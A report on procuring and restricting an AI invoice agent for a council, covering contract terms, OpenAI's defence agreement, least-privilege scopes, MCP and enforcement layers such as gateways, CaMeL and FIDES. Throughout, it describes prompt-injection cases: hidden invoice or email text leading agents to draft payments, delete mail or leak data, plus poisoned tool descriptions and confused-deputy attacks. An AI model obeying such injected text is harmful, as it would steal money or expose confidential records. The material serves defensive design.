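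The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to buy and use AI. Its memoranda bind the agencies and affect suppliers through the agencies' contracts. GSA issued its clause under memorandum M-25-22, which directs agencies to include certain terms in AI contracts, as Wiley explained in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, requires agencies to assess the impact of some AI uses, and the March draft required suppliers to provide information for those assessments. In December 2025 OMB added guidance on political bias in AI models, which according to Crowell & Moring imposes transparency, documentation and disclosure duties on contractors. These documents help an agency learn how a supplier built and tested a product, but an agency that wants the product to be unable to do something still has to write that requirement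 itself.

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a company that provides a high-risk AI system to supply instructions describing the system's capabilities and limitations of performance. A limitation in this sense is something the system does poorly or unreliably. The article doesn't require that the system be unable to do anything, though a buyer could read it that way. A supplier that states its agent is "not designed to release payments", or often misreads handwritten invoices, warns the buyer about relying on the agent for those tasks. The supplier has not promised that the agent lacks the access or the skill to do them. An agent that releases payments badly is worse for the buyer than one that releases them well, and the supplier could accurately describe either as "not designed to release payments".

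The EU AI Act originally applied most duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A buyer who relies on Article 13 therefore needs to confirm which date applies to the product. The listed uses include hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. They do not include matching invoices to orders, so a buyer of an agent for that task would have to ask by contract for the statement of limitations that Article 13 requires.

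Public buyers in the EU can attach model contractual clauses for AI, which a Commission-supported group of procurement specialists updated in March 2025. The full version is for high-risk systems and a lighter version is for other systems; both are voluntary. The clauses turn the EU AI Act's duties, such as those on documentation, record-keeping and human oversight, into obligations between buyer and supplier, and they provide for audits. They leave payment, liability and intellectual property to the main contract. A buyer can add requirements for what the system must be unable to do to the description of its permitted use, but the consequences of failing to meet them have to be set elsewhere in the contract.

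### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models to the US Department of War for use in classified environments, but wanted to restrict how the Department used them. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) names three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The company is confident these limits will hold because the models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates the safety software around them, its security-cleared staff take part, and the contract restricts what the Department may do.

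OpenAI's argument about weapons relies mainly on the model running in the cloud. OpenAI says that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on an edge device, meaning hardware in the field such as a drone's onboard computer, and that the agreement does not provide for this. A drone using a cloud model would lose access to it if the connection dropped. If the Department never holds the weights, it also cannot load them onto a drone, remove the model's safety training or run the model without OpenAI's filters. These access limits hold whatever the Department's lawyers conclude.

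However, the limit excludes less than the red line does. A weapon or command system with a working data link could send sensor data to a cloud model and act on the reply, with no person involved. Delay and jamming would make this impractical for some weapons but not all. To rule it out by architecture, OpenAI would need a further limit, such as an allowlist of software that may call the model, excluding weapon control systems. OpenAI's account describes no such list. On the published facts, the architecture supports the claim that the Department cannot run an OpenAI model on a disconnected weapon, but the broader claim that the models cannot power autonomous weapons also depends on the other safeguards.

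One safeguard is a set of classifiers, programs that label requests or outputs as acceptable or not. OpenAI runs them and can update them, a considerable advantage over a supplier that hands over its model and relies on a usage policy. But classifiers make errors, and they judge only the text they receive. A request to identify vehicles in an image may read the same whether the answer goes to an officer or a missile. Staff with security clearances can investigate context that a classifier misses, but only in the cases they review.

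The contract bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Elsewhere it permits "all lawful purposes". The Department's directive on autonomous weapons, which the contract cites, calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force but does not ban such weapons. Where no rule requires human control, this restriction does not apply. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later relaxation would not loosen it. The published extract gives a version date for the directive but not for "Department policy" in the sentence about human control, so a buyer and a supplier could disagree over which version of that policy applies.

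Cloud-only deployment offers no protection against surveillance, because a cloud model is good at searching large sets of personal records. In its answers, OpenAI lists cloud-only deployment among its reasons for confidence about weapons but not about surveillance, where it relies on its safety software, the contract, existing law and its staff.

Much of the criticism concerned how far a promise of lawful use restrains a government. *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, by the law firm Burr & Forman, recounts that Anthropic refused to accept "all lawful purposes" and that, after the dispute, the government ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic argued that its red lines would not hold under the contracts the Department had offered it. EFF criticised the same phrase in GSA's March draft because, it said, the government interprets the law loosely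 and finds loopholes that allow surveillance. The same objection applies to OpenAI's agreement wherever its limits refer to existing law.

OpenAI replied that the Department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it, and that the contract explicitly excluded it. On 2 March OpenAI announced stronger wording that prohibits deliberate tracking of US persons, including with personal data bought from commercial sources, which closes one of the more obvious gaps. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. If OpenAI issues those agencies no accounts, that restriction is an access limit that someone can check. The other restrictions depend on whether surveillance is "intentional" or "deliberate", which no software test can determine.

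OpenAI can end the contract if the Department breaks the terms, but it would first have to notice the breach in a classified setting and then be willing to cut off a military customer. OpenAI says it does not expect this to happen. The arrangement is still stronger than a usage policy alone because OpenAI can see some of what happens and can stop the service.

The same arrangement has a disadvantage for the council, which lacks the control that reassures OpenAI about its customer. A supplier that hosts the model can add a better filter overnight, but it can replace the model or connect a new tool just as quickly.

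### The terms a buyer needs

The council's contract should attach the inability requirements and the recorded baseline, and then add terms that let it check them and act on the result:

- Test access: before acceptance and at any later time, the council or its chosen tester may attempt every forbidden act on a copy of the system with the same model version, tools, roles and settings, using the agent's own credentials. The supplier's acceptable-use rules do not apply to these tests.
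- Audit: within five working days of a request, the supplier provides a full export of the agent's roles, connections and tool versions, with logs that the agent cannot edit. An independent examiner may inspect the software that enforces each limit, under a duty of confidence.
- Notice of changes: the supplier gives 30 days' notice before it changes the model, a tool, a connection, a permission or the enforcing software, and provides the new version for testing during that time. The old version stays in service until the council accepts the new one. An urgent security fix may go in immediately if it adds no tool, connection or permission.
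- Subcontractors: every company that can change an item in the baseline accepts these terms in writing, and the supplier is liable to the council for that company's breaches.
- Remedies: an open route to a forbidden act is a breach, whether or not anyone has used it. The council may suspend the agent at once without charge. The supplier closes the route, pays for a new test and bears any loss of council money through it, outside the contract's general cap on liability.

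GSA's clause is a useful starting point for test access. The March draft let the government run automated assessments of the deployed system at any time, using its own benchmarks, which it did not have to reveal. Secret test questions make it harder for a supplier to train a model to pass. The final clause keeps the right to automated assessments. These assessments score a model's answers, but the council also needs to send commands to a test copy of the bank connection to check whether the connection rejects them. Standard software terms often forbid attempts to break a product's security, which would make the council's test a breach. GSA resolves such conflicts by giving its clause priority over the supplier's terms of service, and the council should do the same.

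GSA's wording on change notices needs more revision. Under the final clause, a supplier has seven calendar days to report a change that materially weakens guardrails or behavioural constraints, increases bias or degrades performance. In the March draft, the seven days began when the supplier identified the change, so the notice could arrive after the change was live. The wording also suits a chatbot better than an agent. An update that connects the invoice agent to the bank's release function would violate requirement A while leaving its guardrails unchanged and possibly improving its performance. The council's term therefore lists tools, connections and permissions. The June draft did require 30 days' warning of planned material changes, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*. It also gave contractors up to 120 days after starting work to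 disclose which language models they were using, unless the contract set another date. A buyer with a recorded baseline needs to know which models are in use before the first test.

Notice of a model change is of little use unless the buyer has time to test the replacement. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy the GSA clause's combination of notice, access to the successor model, and tests run by the buyer. The March draft set the evaluation period at 30 days for major versions and 15 for minor ones, but required only "reasonable effort" to provide it. For an agent that handles payments, the council should insist on a guaranteed evaluation period.

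The subcontractor term will probably meet the most resistance. Letson, Fuentes and colleagues warned in *GSA's Proposed AI Clause* (2026) that commercial AI vendors might be unwilling or unable to adapt their standard terms to such demands, even when selling to the US government. A small software company that builds an invoice agent on a large developer's model has even less influence over that developer than the government does. If the developer will not sign, the company can still promise to keep the model version fixed where the developer's service allows it, to pass on every notice it receives, and to disconnect the agent if the model changes without warning.

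Buyers should also compare the remedy with the possible loss. The March draft made suppliers expressly liable for the cost of removing a system only if they failed GSA's principles on truthfulness and political neutrality, not if a security limit failed. The final clause caps removal costs at 25% of the affected order. On a £40,000 order that is £10,000, while a single payment to a fraudster posing as a building contractor could be £400,000. Liability for the stolen money would fall under the rest of the contract, where any general cap may well be close to the order's value. The council's remedy therefore sets that cap aside for money lost through a forbidden route, and it takes effect when someone finds the route, before any money has moved.

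Zava cautions that a private buyer should not assume it has GSA's bargaining power, and neither should a single council. The council can concede more on requirement A than on requirement E, because it decides which rights the agent's account has at its bank and in its finance system, and can therefore secure much of requirement A without the supplier's consent. It does not control what the model knows, so if the supplier refuses the testing terms for requirement E, the council should treat that requirement as unmet.

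## Deciding which tools and permissions to grant

The rights the council gives the agent's account can meet most of requirements A to D. The usual rule for choosing them is least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task needs. Developers can apply this rule fairly easily to ordinary software because they know in advance what the program will do, but an agent's task can change with every request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a programmer who asks a browser agent to comment on one issue in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the programmer then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything in GitLab.

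Restricting agents this closely does not yet seem to be standard practice. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle the risks of their agent products, found that nine of 35 participants controlled which data and tools their agents could access.

### Five levels of access

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) divides least privilege for agents into five levels: the tools an agent sees, when it may call them, the arguments it may supply, the data it gets back, and the authority it can pass on.

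An agent that summarises emails does not need tools for sending or deleting them. If the agent is not granted those tools, hidden text in an email cannot make the agent use them, provided that the surrounding program rejects requests for tools that were not granted.

Having a tool is different from being allowed to use it at a given moment. The council's agent, for example, should draft a payment only after it has found a matching order. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common software frameworks for building agents, found that the frameworks let developers choose which tools to expose but did not, by default, check whether each call was authorised.

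Arguments are the values the agent fills in, such as the recipient and the amount. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond OAuth* that a permission to "transfer" covers every amount and every recipient. A spending cap helps only partly, since an agent with a $500 cap could still pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100.

Limiting the data that tools return matters because an agent cannot leak data it never received. A lookup that returns a whole supplier record gives the agent bank details and phone numbers that it may not need. Agents can also include more data than necessary in their own requests. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes software that intercepts tool calls and rewrites them to remove unnecessary personal data.

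The last level covers delegation. If an agent gives a second agent a document to summarise, the second agent should not inherit the right to edit it. Surapani and colleagues warn that instructions tend to lose detail at each handover, so a limit stated only in the original request may disappear.

### Identities and credentials

If the agent logged in as a finance officer, it would have the officer's right to approve payments. The bank could not tell from its records which of them had acted, and blocking the agent would also lock out the officer. The agent therefore needs its own identity. Surapani and colleagues recommend recording an owner, a purpose and a list of permitted tools for each agent before issuing any credentials. They also recommend a "suspended" status separate from retirement, so staff can stop an agent and keep the records of what it did.

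They also warn about "shadow agents", assistants or scripts that run on a borrowed login or a shared key and aren't listed in any inventory. The council's official agent could meet requirement A while an employee's home-made assistant had the right to release payments. Heavy paperwork encourages such workarounds, so registering an agent needs to be easier than avoiding registration.

Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give software access to an account without sharing the password. The service issues a token that carries one or more scopes, which are named permissions such as "read calendar". Most are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, so a token that expires after ten minutes gives a thief much less time to misuse it than a key that lasts a year. Surapani and colleagues favour issuing authority just in time, when a specific action requires it. The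 agent keeps a longer-lived credential that proves which program it is but doesn't permit any action by itself.

A short-lived token can still outlast its task or expire halfway through. *CreepScope* (2026), which measures how much authority agents retain after using it, distinguishes checking each call from keeping access low over the agent's whole working life. Software can correctly check every call against a grant that should already have ended.

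### What a scope allows

Separating read access from write access is an obvious early step, but the names of scopes do not always show what the scopes allow. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng et al., 2025) examined the permissions of ten popular applications. Gmail has 79 operations but only ten scopes, so a single scope can allow many operations. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading events allows fewer operations than the scope for reading public events, although the names suggest the opposite.

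Zhu and colleagues then compared the permissions that nine ChatGPT and Claude connectors requested with those their advertised functions needed. Six requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 operations when 32 would have been enough, and it could change and delete emails even though its interface described only reading them. The companies may have corrected these connectors since, but a buyer still needs to compare the permissions a connector requests with its advertised functions.

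Read access also carries risks, because an agent that can read every order and supplier record has the data that requirement C is meant to protect.

### Standing grants and grants for each task

A standing grant gives an agent access once and leaves it in place. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement in companies, where an agent holds every tool its role might need during every task. Researchers have built several systems that instead work out a grant for each task, and these differ mainly in what they base the grant on.

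MiniScope bases it on the agent's plan. The agent submits a list of the operations it intends to use, and a solver chooses scopes by this rule:

minimise Σ cost(v)·x(v), subject to Σ x(v) ≥ 1 over the scopes v that allow operation i, for every operation i in the plan

Here x(v) is 1 if the solver grants scope v and 0 if it does not, and cost(v) is the number of operations that the scope allows. Suppose the council's agent needs to read one order and one supplier record. A scope for reading all finance data covers both and allows 18 operations. A scope for orders allows four, and a scope for suppliers allows three. The solver picks these two narrower scopes, which allow seven operations in total instead of 18. When Zhu and colleagues asked leading language models of 2025 to choose the scopes, the models found the best answer only 70–83% of the time.

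A single smallest grant does not always exist. If one scope allows reading orders and editing notes, and another allows reading orders and viewing salaries, neither contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) observes that MiniScope uses its cost formula to choose in such cases and does not discuss whether the answer is unique. Counting operations would treat notes and salaries as equally sensitive, so the council would need to set its own costs.

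The larger problem is that an attacker can influence the plan. Zhu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to reply to an email about an event. The email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards, and the agent adds a deletion to its plan. MiniScope calculates the least access this plan needs and asks the user to approve it. The attack fails only if the user notices the deletion and refuses. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the user's habits. MiniScope also does not prevent misuse within a scope the user has already granted, so an agent with permission to send email can send anything to anyone.

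PAuth, which Sharma and colleagues built, grants permission based on the user's own words and checks the arguments of each call. Suppose a user writes, "If the balance of my Citi credit card is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account." The user digitally signs this text, and both banks receive it. Each bank's language model translates the text into simple code, from which ordinary software derives the exact call that the bank should expect. If Citi reports and signs a balance of $1,200, Chase will accept a payment of $300 to Citi. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user first.

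In tests, PAuth allowed all 100 tasks that were fully spelled out and stopped all 634 calls that departed from them. With the tasks' original, vaguer wording, 29 of the 100 needed extra approval. Each service must adopt PAuth or sit behind a trusted intermediary that has. PAuth also reveals the text of the task to every service involved.

PAuth assumes that users review each task carefully before signing. If a task refers to "the third address in my contacts file", the agent can replace those words with the address itself, highlight it and ask the user to sign the new version. A compromised agent could insert an attacker's address instead, and if the user signed, the services would enforce that version. Surapani and colleagues similarly warn that a manipulated prompt could lead to a request for a broader grant than the user intended. The 634 test calls all departed from a correct task, so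 they do not show how often people would sign a bad one.

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) decides at each step which tools an agent can use. It labels tools that only read as low-risk and tools that change something as high-risk. If the agent proposes only low-risk calls, it keeps every low-risk tool. If it proposes only high-risk calls, it gets just the tools it named, and if it proposes a mixture, the high-risk calls must wait. A manipulated agent that proposes only a payment therefore keeps the payment tool. The remaining barrier is a language model that compares the call with a summary of the task so far, and that summary draws on earlier tool results, which may include the attacker's text. Betser and colleagues report low attack success on AgentDojo, a common test of prompt injection, with running time about 1.85 times as long and costs about twice as high. The council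 could not use this check to meet requirement A, because a model's judgement is not an access limit.

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, use recorded facts instead of a judgement. Each risky tool t has a set of required authorisations α(t), such as "payment confirmed", and the agent sees the tool only when

α(t) ⊆ s

where s is the set of facts recorded so far. Only trusted steps, such as a user's confirmation, may record an authorisation. Iyer and Babu tested seven language models, each in 240 trials with injected instructions. With a filter that showed each tool when it was useful for the task, the models called the attacker's chosen tool in 25% of trials. Once the tool also needed authorisation, they never called it. When the injected text could forge the authorisation, the rate returned to 25%. That figure reflects the design of the test, in which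 a quarter of the tasks offered a risky shortcut, so it does not predict a rate in real use.

The gate also does not check arguments, so an agent could still pay the wrong amount after someone confirms a payment. The test counts reading an email as a way to confirm a recipient, based on verified information about the message. The council should be stricter, because a fraudster's email can come from a genuine address.

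All four systems need a trustworthy starting point, which the invoice agent mostly lacks. Nobody at the council writes a request for each invoice, so the work starts with an outsider's email. A grant based on that email would let the outsider help set the agent's permissions. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a better approach, in which software limits authority for the whole task before the agent reads any outside text, and any second agent gets its authority from within that limit. The council can set a fixed limit for the agent's role and narrow it for each invoice using its own records. Because the job is repetitive, the fixed limit can be tight, and grants for each task add less than they would for a general assistant.

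### Tools that contain many actions

A short allowlist can still permit almost anything if one of its entries is a general-purpose tool. The coding agent in the *Authority Is Not a String* experiments has four built-in tools: a file reader, a file writer, a file editor and a command line. The command line accepts any text as a command, so it can also read, write and edit files, install software or contact another computer. Removing the write tool would therefore do little to stop the agent from writing files.

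An agent with a browser can do whatever its logged-in account can do on every site it reaches. A code interpreter can perform any action that its environment allows. Whether a database tool can delete records depends on the rights of the database account it uses, not on the tool's name.

Microsoft's Payables Agent is a milder case. It works through screens, so a buyer would learn more from its account's permissions than from a list of its tools. Software outside the model can confine general-purpose tools such as a command line or a browser, but matching invoices to orders requires neither. It is easier for the council to leave them out and supply specific operations instead.

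### Permissions that are harmful together

Some permissions are fairly safe alone but dangerous in combination. If an agent can read private data, read text from outsiders, and send information out, an outsider can write an instruction that makes it send out the private data. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". It explains the GitHub case in which an agent published the contents of a private repository.

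Removing any one of the three abilities blocks the route. The council cannot remove the first two, because its orders are confidential and its invoices come from outsiders, so it has to restrict what the agent can send. The four fixed replies in clause C2 are there for this purpose. The council also needs to consider less obvious ways the agent could send data. Opening a web page sends the page's address to whoever runs the site, and that address can contain data. A payment reference can also carry data, because it appears on the supplier's bank statement.

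Other combinations of permissions are also risky in payment work. An agent that can both create suppliers and draft payments could invent a supplier and draft a payment to it, which is why accountants usually give those jobs to different people. Noyan's design includes a list of forbidden combinations, a ceiling for each role, and a classifier that identifies the current task. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) also finds that risks compound when capabilities combine, and concludes that fixing individual weaknesses is not enough.

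Permissions held by different agents can also combine. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how this happens within an organisation. For example, the invoice agent could leave a note, and a second agent with release rights could act on it. With more than a few agents, the council would need a program to search for these combinations.

### The confused deputy

In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described a related problem in a paper called *The Confused Deputy*. A compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records. The compiler was a deputy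 for two parties and had no way to specify whose authority it was using.

An agent that reads an outsider's text while holding its owner's credentials is in a similar position. Surapani and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise invoices, and one message contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the original task was read-only. The payment service accepts the finance agent's call because it carries a valid credential, which identifies the caller but doesn't show that the request came from a stranger's email.

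A supplier could confuse the council's agent even when no payment is involved, for example by writing, "Please confirm what you still owe Smith & Co, so that we can reconcile our accounts." The agent is allowed to read that record and to answer suppliers, so it would be using both tools normally, but this supplier has no right to the answer. Limiting the agent's authority to the case it is handling is a better safeguard than using a more capable model, which might recognise the trick. While the agent processes an invoice, the finance system should return only the order that the invoice quotes and the record of the supplier on that order.

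### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reported that MCP's main software kits were downloaded nearly half a billion times a month. A typical setup can involve a user, a host program that runs the agent, one or more clients inside that program, and several servers that offer tools (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*).

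A server lists its tools on request. Each entry contains the tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the arguments it accepts. The host shows this list to the model, and the client passes the model's calls to the server.

MCP uses OAuth for authorisation, but IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, notes that this part of the standard is optional and that human oversight of tool calls is only recommended. A system can therefore follow MCP without restricting anything. The standard also recommends that agents start with minimal scopes and request more when they need them. That suits a general assistant but could undermine requirement D, because a busy administrator may approve every request. The council's authorisation server should refuse any scope above the agent's ceiling, whoever approves it.

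According to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the July 2026 version removed sessions, and a server's list of tools no longer varies between connections. A buyer who wants to show an agent only six tools therefore needs a separate server that offers only those six, or a filter in front of the full server. Servers that need to keep information between calls now issue a handle, which the agent passes back as an ordinary argument. Because the model fills in arguments, the server should check that each handle belongs to the account using it. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the new version shifts enforcement from the protocol to the organisations and developers that use it.

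A buyer should record the protocol version in the baseline, because MCP is still changing. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity and security for large organisations among the priorities for future versions, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) describes a plan for two releases a year.

MCP servers can also label their tools, for example as read-only or destructive (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, 2026). The server's developer chooses the labels, so a careless or dishonest developer can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only.

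Tool descriptions are also a risk because the model may follow them as instructions. Betser and colleagues tested attacks in which a tool's description contained a hidden instruction to use another tool as well. They then ran each tool and wrote a new description based on what it did. With the new descriptions, none of these attacks succeeded. Their method also rebuilds the list of tools from the agent's code and behaviour. Across 500 test agents, it missed 0.3% of the tools and listed none that didn't exist.

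A test shows only what a tool did during that test. A tool that reads invoices correctly in a test could forward copies of them a month later. The permissions of the account the tool uses are better evidence of what it cannot do. If the account cannot write to the supplier records, a tool falsely labeled "read-only" cannot use it to change them.

### The invoice agent's permissions

Suppose the council's finance system comes with an MCP connector that also covers the invoice mailbox and offers 40 operations. Of these, 18 read records, 12 create or change them, 5 approve or release payments, 3 manage users and roles, and 2 send or export data. The council keeps 6: 3 that read records, 2 that create or change them, and 1 that sends data.

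| Operation | What the agent supplies | Limits | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get next invoice | Nothing | Invoice mailbox only, one at a time | Text of the invoice |
| Find order | Order number | Must appear on the invoice; three lookups per invoice | Supplier name, items, unpaid balance |
| Check supplier | Account number on the invoice | Supplier on that order only; one check per invoice | Match or no match |
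| Draft payment | Amount | No more than the unpaid balance; one draft per invoice | Draft number |
| Flag invoice | One of eight reason codes | No free text | Confirmation |
| Queue reply | One of four messages | Address from the supplier record; one reply per invoice | Confirmation |

The finance system fills in everything else, including the payee, the bank account and the payment reference. The council removes the other 34 operations from the list of tools and the matching rights from the agent's account. If it changed only the list, anyone who stole the agent's credential could call the release operation directly.

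For requirement A, the agent loses all five operations that approve or release payments. The limits on arguments reduce the harm if an officer approves a bad draft. Suppose an order is worth £12,000 and the council has already paid £9,000. The agent can draft a payment of at most £3,000, and only to the supplier's recorded account. Without these limits, hidden text in an invoice could lead it to draft a £400,000 payment to a fraudster, and the officer would be the only remaining safeguard.

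Meeting Requirement B takes more than removing the operations that edit supplier records. The drafting operation also doesn't take the payee as an argument, because an agent that could type a bank account into a draft could redirect a payment without changing any record. Using reason codes instead of free text helps too, because a manipulated agent could use free text to write a convincing note asking staff to update a supplier's bank details. No restriction on the agent will prevent a fraudster from emailing the staff directly.

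For requirement C, the agent cannot export data, and each reply is one of four fixed messages. A fraudster who quotes another supplier's order number learns nothing, because the reply goes to the address in that supplier's record. But the model receives every invoice and order that the agent reads. If the model runs on its provider's computers, those computers must be on the council's list of permitted systems.

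To meet requirement D, the agent loses the three operations that manage users and roles, and the authorisation server refuses requests for wider scopes. The council also has to prevent the agent from changing the connector's settings, since that could restore the other 34 operations.

These limits create extra work. If 150 of the council's 1,000 monthly invoices do not quote an order number, the agent can only flag them, and staff must match them by hand. The council could let the agent search all orders by supplier name, but hidden text in an invoice could then direct it to other suppliers' orders. Surapani and colleagues recommend judging such restrictions by wrongful refusals and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent. The council could run the agent for a month, count the invoices staff had to handle, and then decide whether the search is worth the added risk.

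## Enforcing the limits outside the model

The council could write "never release a payment" in the invoice agent's instructions, and the agent would probably comply almost every time. But the model reads that instruction as part of the same text as the invoices, so its effect depends on what else the model has read. An access limit has to come from software that blocks every forbidden request, whatever led the model to make it.

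Christodorescu and colleagues compare a language model's adherence to a policy with a protection built into computer processors. An operating system can mark an area of memory as holding only data, and the processor then never runs anything in that area as a program. Engineers can build other defences on this protection because it works every time. They cannot rely on a language model in the same way, because nobody can prove that it will always follow a policy, and attackers can run automated searches for harmless-looking text that makes it break one.

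An enforcement point is the place where software allows or blocks an action. Like any runtime monitor, it must see every relevant action and be protected from the agent. It must also be small enough for someone to check completely. An engineer can read and test every line of a program that compares two account numbers, which nobody can do with a language model. Surapani and colleagues recommend checking authority at each tool call instead of trusting a broad credential issued when the agent starts. If the agent can edit the file containing the rules, it can in effect grant itself permissions, which breaks requirement D.

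### Where the checks can go

The service that receives a request is the most important place to check it. The council's finance system, for example, looks up the rights of the account that made a call and refuses any action the account has no right to take, whether the call came from the model, a script or a thief with the agent's credential. This works only if the service checks every operation, including those in older, rarely used interfaces, and the agent cannot obtain a more powerful credential. The check also does not cover the reason for a call, so it cannot stop a confused deputy from misusing its rights.

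A gateway is a program between the agent and its tools that examines each call before passing it on. It can block calls that the service would accept, such as a second draft for the same invoice, but it protects only the tools connected through it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a gateway that can run as a separate program, which requires no changes to the agent but does not cover tools built into it. The council can remove such tools. It can also store the finance system's credential in the gateway, so that the agent has no credential to present if it contacts the finance system directly.

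Agents that work through screens need a different kind of gateway, because rules about clicks do little to limit what an agent can do. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that applies its rules to the messages a browser sends to a website. Whatever the agent clicks, the browser has to send a message that identifies the action. The rules rely on the website's developers to explain what each message does.

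Operating-system isolation restricts which files a program can open and which other programs it can start or interfere with. A virtual machine goes further by running the agent on a simulated computer with its own operating system. Either can keep the agent away from the council's other files, and from the gateway if that runs elsewhere. The buyer must assume that the isolating software has no exploitable flaw and that nobody has connected an unnecessary folder or credential to the sandbox. Isolation also can't distinguish a draft payment from a release, because at that level both are just data sent to the finance system. For the council, it is mainly useful for protecting the other checks from tampering.

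A firewall outside the virtual machine can enforce clause C1 by blocking the agent's outgoing traffic to every address that is not in Annex 2. This works only if the permitted computers do not pass data on to anyone else, but a mail server does. Firewalls also usually cannot read encrypted messages, so clause C2, which covers the content of replies, needs a check at the gateway or in the finance system.

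These layers compensate for each other's weaknesses. If the firewall lets the agent's virtual machine contact only the gateway, every call has to go through the gateway. If the gateway then wrongly passes a release command, the finance system still rejects it because the agent's account has no release right. The council should make sure that one administrator's mistake cannot disable both the gateway's check and the finance system's.

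### Separating instructions from data

To deal with the confused deputy problem, researchers have designed several systems that track where instructions and data came from.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. It develops Simon Willison's proposal to split the work between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how the parts fit together. A planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short Python program. For "send Julie a summary of the meeting notes", the program would fetch the notes, have them summarised and send the result to Julie. A second, quarantined model with no tools writes the summary. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores the notes and the summary in variables that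 the planning model never reads.

Text hidden in the notes can therefore influence the summary but cannot add a step to the plan. If the plan contains a choice, such as "if the notes mention a deadline, add it to the calendar", the text may affect which branch runs, but both branches were already in the plan. The interpreter also labels each value with its origin and permitted readers, copies those labels to anything derived from the value, and checks them before each tool call. A policy can then block an email containing private data if the recipient is not permitted to read that data.

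This protection depends on the interpreter, which is harder to check because it runs Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on using such defences in companies, notes that Python has features that make programs difficult to analyse in advance, and recommends a simpler language designed for security. The planning model also needs the format of each tool's output beforehand, because it writes the code that processes the output without seeing it.

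The protection can also fail when one CaMeL agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. The coordinator put text from the database into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. An instruction planted in the database then led the third agent to email the applicants' data to an outsider, although each agent followed CaMeL's rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately between agents and having the interpreter block any instruction that depends on a tool's output. If the council adds a second agent, it will need the same separation.

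FIDES takes a more flexible approach, in which the agent can still decide each step as it goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built it at Microsoft. Every piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result gets the more restrictive label of each kind:

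integrity(x, y) = trusted only if x and y are both trusted

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If finance and procurement staff may read a supplier record, and finance and depot staff may read an order, only finance staff may read a note based on both. The model's output takes its labels from everything in the model's context. Once the model has read an outsider's email, its next tool call counts as untrusted, and a policy can block untrusted calls with serious consequences. A separate policy can block a message unless every recipient is allowed to read it.

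An agent under these rules could do little after opening its first email. FIDES therefore puts untrusted data in variables that the model can pass to tools without reading them. If the agent needs to learn something from the data, it can ask a quarantined model a question with a restricted answer, such as whether an email requests a meeting. A yes or no is too short to contain a hidden instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on it.

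FIDES tracks data that the agent copies or transforms, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of actions. A stricter property, noninterference, would cover such inferences, but Costa and colleagues judged it too restrictive for practical use. FIDES alone would therefore not satisfy clause C2.

### Rules for each tool call

Progent uses explicit rules about tools and their arguments. For example, a rule might let the agent draft a payment only if the amount is at most £3,000 and the account is the one on record. The gateway first applies the rules that forbid calls, then the rules that allow them, and blocks any call that no rule covers.

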